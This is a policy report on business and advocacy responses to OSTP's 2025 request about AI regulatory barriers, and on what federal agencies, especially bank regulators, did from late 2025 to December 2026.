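OSTP had asked about federal rules, but the Chamber and Alliance for the Future both began with state laws. Alliance for the Future put a single national framework first among its six priorities. Axios listed preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, among the main demands of industry groups and some think tanks.

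Fruits and colleagues made the most detailed case. A company that sells hiring software in New York City, Colorado and California has to follow three sets of definitions, paperwork and disclosure duties. A large company can spread that cost over more customers than a start-up can. One state's law may also affect the whole country, because developers usually build a model for a national market. Their example was a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. They argued that it sets a national standard because nobody can train a separate model for each state. But complying with the law doesn't require a different model, and a developer can publish the same document everywhere.

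Some commenters wanted Congress to bar states from regulating how companies design, train and test AI models. They modeled the proposal on a 1978 law that stops states from regulating airline prices and routes. States could still enforce general laws on fraud, discrimination and safety. California's and New York City's rules on hiring software might therefore survive, because California's are part of its general employment discrimination law and New York City's apply to tools that employers use.

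Public Citizen wanted federal standards to be a minimum that states could exceed, since states can respond faster to new harms. It saw state laws as filling a gap that Congress had left. EPIC reminded OSTP of public opposition to an earlier proposal for a federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

The first of two large numbers the Chamber relied on was the more than 1,100 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, a count that Fruits and colleagues attributed to the National Conference of State Legislatures. A bill that does not pass creates no compliance costs, though a company may still pay lawyers to track it. According to the Common Sense Institute (2025), only four states had broad framework laws on AI, although more than 40 had laws on specific topics such as deepfakes.

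The Chamber also told OSTP that Colorado's 2024 law on AI in important decisions could mean up to 40,000 fewer jobs. This second number came from the same institute, a Colorado research group founded by business and community leaders, which describes itself as a voice for free enterprise. The law required companies to assess and manage the risk of discrimination, tell people when AI was involved and let them appeal.

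In *Unintended Costs*, the institute's Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. They did not estimate what compliance would cost the companies affected. With the assumed increase, their economic model produced a loss of roughly 40,000 jobs in 2030. They called 1% a minimal burden, but a hospital's production costs include nurses, buildings and medicines, most of which have nothing to do with AI. If the true increase were a tenth as large, the loss would presumably be much smaller.

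The institute's other results depend just as heavily on the assumptions:

| What the institute assumed | Jobs lost in Colorado in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Production costs rise by 1% in six sectors | About 40,000 |
| The technology sector's contribution to growth falls by about 40% | 30,359 |
| Companies spend more on complying when they use AI in personnel decisions | 1,480 |
| Venture capital investment grows 39.6% less | 764 |
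| Venture capital investment grows 17% less | 328 |

The institute took the venture capital percentages from a study of the European Union's general privacy law, which covers much more than AI. Its analysis left out most effects on consumers, including any benefit from fairer decisions. The Chamber mentioned none of this to OSTP. In a separate analysis, the Chamber's Jordan Crenshaw drew on the same method to project the effects of a nationwide Colorado-style law, so his projection is subject to the same uncertainty.

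Colorado has since narrowed the law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), so the projection no longer describes the rules companies face there. The hiring software example is better evidence for preemption than either number, because it identifies duties that differ.

### Copyright and the price of training data

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, said copyright may be the biggest obstacle to AI development. It counted more than 50 lawsuits against AI companies, with potential liability in the trillions of dollars. American law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", especially if the copier transforms the material into something new. R Street argued that training qualifies because a model learns syntax, style and meaning from a text and does not store the text for readers. If a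 model reproduces a protected work, a court can deal with that output separately.

R Street also rejected the theory of "market dilution", which the Copyright Office has advanced. Suppose a model trained on romance novels helps people produce thousands of new ones, and human novelists sell fewer books. Under this theory, the lost sales could count against the developer even if none of the new books copies an old one. R Street considered such losses the result of ordinary competition, like the competition painters once faced from photography.

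The News/Media Alliance's *Response to the Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) denied that copyright is a barrier. The alliance represents more than 2,200 publishers, who do not want to give away articles to services that then compete with them for readers. It cited over 150 licensing deals between rights holders and AI developers as proof that a market can work. It also argued that the deals give developers reliable material and protection from lawsuits.

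These deals show that developers will pay for valuable collections, but they don't disprove R Street's main objection to compulsory licensing, that no one could negotiate over the billions of items in a large training set. Like R Street, the alliance wanted voluntary licences, including collective ones that cover many publishers at once. The two sides disagreed less about licensing than about what happens without a licence. If training is fair use, a developer can abandon a negotiation and use whatever it has lawfully obtained; otherwise, the publisher can refuse or sue, and can charge more.

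Both sides were content to let the courts apply existing copyright law, which left OSTP little to reform, but they disagreed about foreign policy. Some countries have copyright exceptions that let developers copy works for text and data mining, often unless the owner opts out. The News/Media Alliance wanted the administration to oppose any expansion of these exceptions, while R Street wanted it to promote fair use abroad.

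The alliance also supported legislation that would make developers disclose their training data and make web crawlers identify themselves. It cited TollBit, a company that tracks AI crawlers, which reported that 13.3% of AI bot visits ignored a site's instructions to stay away. Disclosure would help publishers find out who had used their work, so that they could negotiate or sue.

### Too many rules or too few staff

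OSTP had also asked whether agencies lack the skills and capacity to use the powers they have. The Partnership for Public Service (2025), a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government, submitted comments on 24 October. Most of the Chamber's letter was about rules, but its last point before the conclusion was that many agencies lack the expertise and staff to evaluate AI systems promptly. The Chamber asked for more investment in them, which was an awkward request while the administration was shrinking the federal workforce.

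Some delays described in the letters support the Chamber's point. Fruits and colleagues reported that the FAA takes 90 days on average to process waivers from its drone rules. The agency already has the power to grant the waivers, so a new law would not necessarily speed them up. The vehicle safety agency likewise had the power to grant General Motors' petition for a driverless car but never decided on the petition.

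But that petition process also has a legal limit. R Street pointed out that an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year, which it considered far too few for a commercial service. It asked Congress to raise the limit to at least 100,000 and to require a decision within six months. More staff could help the agency meet that deadline, but they could not approve more vehicles than the law allows. Without more staff, officials who run out of time may refuse an application or approve it without checking it properly.

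Fruits and colleagues suggested that OSTP set up a centre to help agencies evaluate pilot projects and requests for waivers. The centre would keep standard templates and a library of successful cases so that agencies would not have to start from nothing. This would be a large task for an office as small as OSTP, but the proposal could appeal to both sides because an agency needs much the same expertise to approve a safe system quickly as to recognise an unsafe one.

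## November 2025 to December 2026: what OSTP and the agencies did next

Under the Action Plan, OSTP was to ask which federal rules hinder AI and then work with agencies to change them. It finished the first task when comments closed on 27 October 2025, but it has published little about the second. Within six months, bank regulators replaced one of the documents that businesses had complained about, but they did not credit OSTP's request.

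### OSTP after the deadline

In *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, Kratsios (2026) told a House subcommittee on 14 January that OSTP was working with industry and the public to "relieve innovators of undue regulatory burdens". He cited the request as the start of this work. His written statement did not name any rule OSTP wanted to change, describe what commenters had asked for or give a date for the next step. The comment deadline had passed only eleven weeks earlier, and OSTP, a small office, had hundreds of letters to read.

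In *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, audited progress on the Plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed a public output for seven, partly implemented 54 and was still working on nine. It could not verify progress on the other 33.

The Wilson Center credited OSTP with starting the promised regulatory review by issuing the request, but mentioned no results. The two later actions it listed alongside the request, an executive order and a litigation task force, target state laws, whereas OSTP had asked about federal ones. The request fits the center's observation that departments' record is strongest on recommendations they can satisfy by issuing a document.

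Searches turned up no OSTP summary of the comments and no list of rules it wants to change. The closest document is *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report on American science in general that Kratsios released in July 2026. It calls for fewer regulatory barriers, new ways of funding research and more use of AI in laboratories, according to ANI's *White House Science Report* (2026).

OSTP may have raised the complaints with agencies privately. But without a published summary, companies that wrote to OSTP cannot tell whether anyone accepted their arguments, and groups such as EPIC cannot tell which protections OSTP would like to loosen.

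### The replacement of SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their model risk guidance, which the Chamber had called de facto regulation. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13.

All three agencies also rescinded a 2021 statement on the models banks use to detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two more rescinded documents: a booklet in the OCC's examination handbook and 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

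Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by a law firm, compares the old and new texts. The main differences are:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | $1 billion or more in assets | More than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods, and no longer those that are merely mathematical; simple spreadsheets and fixed rules are out |
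| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how it changes |
| Who should validate it | Staff independent of the developers, with detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | Experts independent enough to be objective; the quality of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |
| Departing from the guidance | Examiners could criticise it | No supervisory criticism for that reason alone |

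For example, a regional bank with $12 billion in assets might use machine learning to flag suspicious card payments. Under the old guidance, it was supposed to review the software every year and have independent staff validate it. The bank is below the new $30 billion threshold, so it can now generally follow its own procedures. The new guidance may still be relevant if the bank relies on many complex models or has moved into activities unusual for a community bank.

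A bank with $200 billion in assets would still be covered, because software that scores payments is neither generative nor agentic. But the bank could decide how often to validate the software based on the risk. If it judged another model immaterial, it might only have to list that model and watch for changes that would make it matter more. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it if the bank pays closer attention to the model's limits and considers controls such as restrictions on its use.

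The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is more careful, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism. The qualifier matters because a footnote in the Federal Reserve's text preserves the regulators' power to act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor model management. An examiner should therefore not criticize a bank just for skipping a validation that the guidance recommends, but can still intervene if the unchecked model leads the bank to make reckless loans.

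These changes gave businesses much of what they had asked OSTP for. Business Roundtable had requested the exclusion of generative and agentic AI. The Chamber had sought an exemption for lower-risk models. It got lighter treatment for immaterial models and a general promise that departing from the guidance would not bring criticism, which goes further than its request.

### Why the bank regulators acted

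The regulators did not attribute any of this to OSTP. In its cover letter, the Federal Reserve cited its supervisory experience, advances in modelling, and industry feedback "accumulated over the past fifteen years". The OCC gave much the same reasons and referred to its earlier clarification for community banks.

In that 2025 clarification, the OCC told community banks that they did not have to validate their models every year. The OCC described it as the first step in a broader review of its model guidance for banks of all sizes, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*. In May 2026 the OCC (2026) said relief for community banks was still a priority. Orrick saw the new guidance as part of a wider effort by the banking agencies to prescribe less and focus on material financial risks.

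Banks could also reach these regulators without going through OSTP. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the new guidance and said his association had consistently urged an update. He complained that the old guidance predated generative AI and had caused "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty". The association had written to OSTP too. The letters to OSTP may have added some weight, but the regulators had enough reasons to act without them.

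The Chamber's complaint about de facto regulation also had support from inside the government. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although the regulators called it guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article otherwise critical of the change, reports this conclusion.

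### What the new guidance left open

The American Banker article accepts that the old guidance fitted large language models badly, but objects that the regulators removed it without supplying a replacement. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner and an independent validator. Agentic AI may instead consist of several programs that pass work to one another, so one program's mistake becomes the next one's input. For example, one agent might misread an applicant's income, a second might use that figure to set a credit limit, and a third might send the offer. Checking each agent separately could miss the error, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result.

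In a footnote to the guidance, the agencies tell banks to manage the risks of any tool outside its scope through their general risk management. Banks still have to guess which controls an examiner will consider adequate, an uncertainty similar to the one they had complained about. The agencies said in April that they would soon issue their own request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

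The rules on money laundering have a smaller gap. The 2021 statement explained how banks could avoid duplicate testing and update their detection systems quickly. As Orrick points out, the regulators withdrew it without a replacement, so no separate guidance now covers those points. The change also leaves open the Chamber's question of whether AI may decide to file a suspicious activity report without human review.

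On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the larger gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which gives its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI in everyday business. The title refers to AI, not to machines that surpass humans. In September President Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and had given his science adviser, Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

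The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems. It has sixteen components, including human oversight, data governance, testing and recovery from failures. Its central idea is that controls should depend on the possible consequences of a failure, not on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

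The OCC's framework does not require banks to treat AI as a separate category of risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it also creates no supervisory expectations for banks. It is still useful to them because it shows what an examiner may ask about. Only the OCC issued it, so it does not bind examiners at the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

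By then some officials had begun to worry about too little oversight. Six people familiar with the matter said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that examiners need this power to keep up with risks that AI makes worse (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

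### The other requests

The Wilson Center's audit mentions no changes by the FDA on medical software, NHTSA on driverless cars, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on credit decisions or FedRAMP on AI products. This is only weak evidence that they made none, because the audit followed the Action Plan's recommendations rather than listing every rule these agencies revised.

The FDA, NHTSA and FedRAMP had started working on the relevant problems before OSTP asked about them. Trump's April 2025 order against disparate impact gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a separate reason to reconsider its credit rules. So a later change by any of the four would not by itself show that the letters to OSTP caused it.

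The health department, which includes the FDA, opened its own consultation on speeding up AI adoption. It closed on 23 February 2026, according to an unofficial online tracker of federal AI consultations. Companies that had already described their problems to OSTP had to consider writing again to the department, which could change the rules itself.

Federal agencies acted more visibly on the permits and grid connections that businesses wanted for data centres. The Wilson Center reported that a QTS data-centre expansion in Richmond had become the first such project in FAST-41, a federal programme that coordinates permits for large projects, followed by a technology campus in Ohio. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users.

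Trump signed the order behind the permitting effort two months before OSTP's request, on the day the Action Plan came out, as Kratsios recalled in the Senate testimony published by Hendrix (2025) in *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*. The Wilson Center found no evidence yet that permits or grid connections had become faster.

The Wilson Center praised new agreements that give agencies negotiated access to commercial AI systems. The agreements may help companies sell to the government, but they do not resolve companies' complaint about having to recertify cloud services when they add AI. Small companies still face long procurement cycles. According to the audit, a start-up may need to raise money twice in the time it takes a new supplier to win one federal contract.

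### State laws and the search for a national standard

The White House acted faster on state laws. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, according to *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* on the government's AI website. The order set up a process for identifying state AI laws that the administration might challenge and linked that process to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force solely to contest such laws.

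An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration also needed Congress. Trump told Kratsios and David Sacks, then his adviser on AI, to draft legislation. At the January hearing, Kratsios said the proposal should leave some lawful state measures alone, such as those on child safety and on the states' own use of AI (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Like Fruits and colleagues, he argued that a patchwork of state laws favours large companies. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the full committee, called the order unconstitutional and objected that it threatened states with losing billions in broadband funding.

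In March 2026 the administration sent Congress its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, asking for a national standard that would override some state AI laws but preserve state powers over matters such as zoning, child protection and public services. This resembles what Fruits and colleagues had recommended to OSTP, although industry had been calling for preemption long before it wrote to the office.

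The framework also asked Congress to expand regulatory sandboxes. Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act, from September 2025, would give OSTP a much larger role in this by having it run a programme through which companies could apply to waive or modify federal regulations that obstruct their AI products. Cruz said in the hearing that Hendrix published that the government could grant a request for two years under a written agreement requiring the company to accept responsibility for reducing risks to health and consumers.

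This would address OSTP's main weakness, that it can collect complaints but has no formal process for resolving them. The objection is that companies could use a White House office to get around protections written by specialist agencies. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* attacked the bill as an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

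### From removing rules to vetting models

In June 2026 the administration moved towards more oversight of the most advanced models. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June (Federal Register, 2026). Its section on "Secure Frontier Model Deployment" gave the Treasury and several security agencies 60 days to develop a voluntary framework under which AI companies would disclose their models to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the president's assistant for science and technology among the officials responsible. Kratsios, who had earlier asked which rules to remove, holds that post and so was helping to design the framework.

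The Congressional Research Service also noted that some tasks in the order resemble those in Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked. The change unsettled companies that had counted on a hands-off approach, and some in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The same month, the administration used a temporary export control to limit foreign access to an Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around the model's safeguards.

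The framework was still secret in October, when Democrats were demanding answers about it, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had nevertheless already reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A company can cite a published regulation when it asks for relief, as OSTP had invited companies to do in 2025, but it would find it much harder to object to the details of an unpublished process.

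Curi also described a new White House task force on AI, which has 120 days to advise the president. Scott Kupor, its co-chair, warned against fixed rules that could soon be out of date and suggested that different agencies might regulate different uses of AI. Kratsios had favoured much the same approach in 2025. Kupor planned to start by asking companies in energy, manufacturing, security and financial services for their views.
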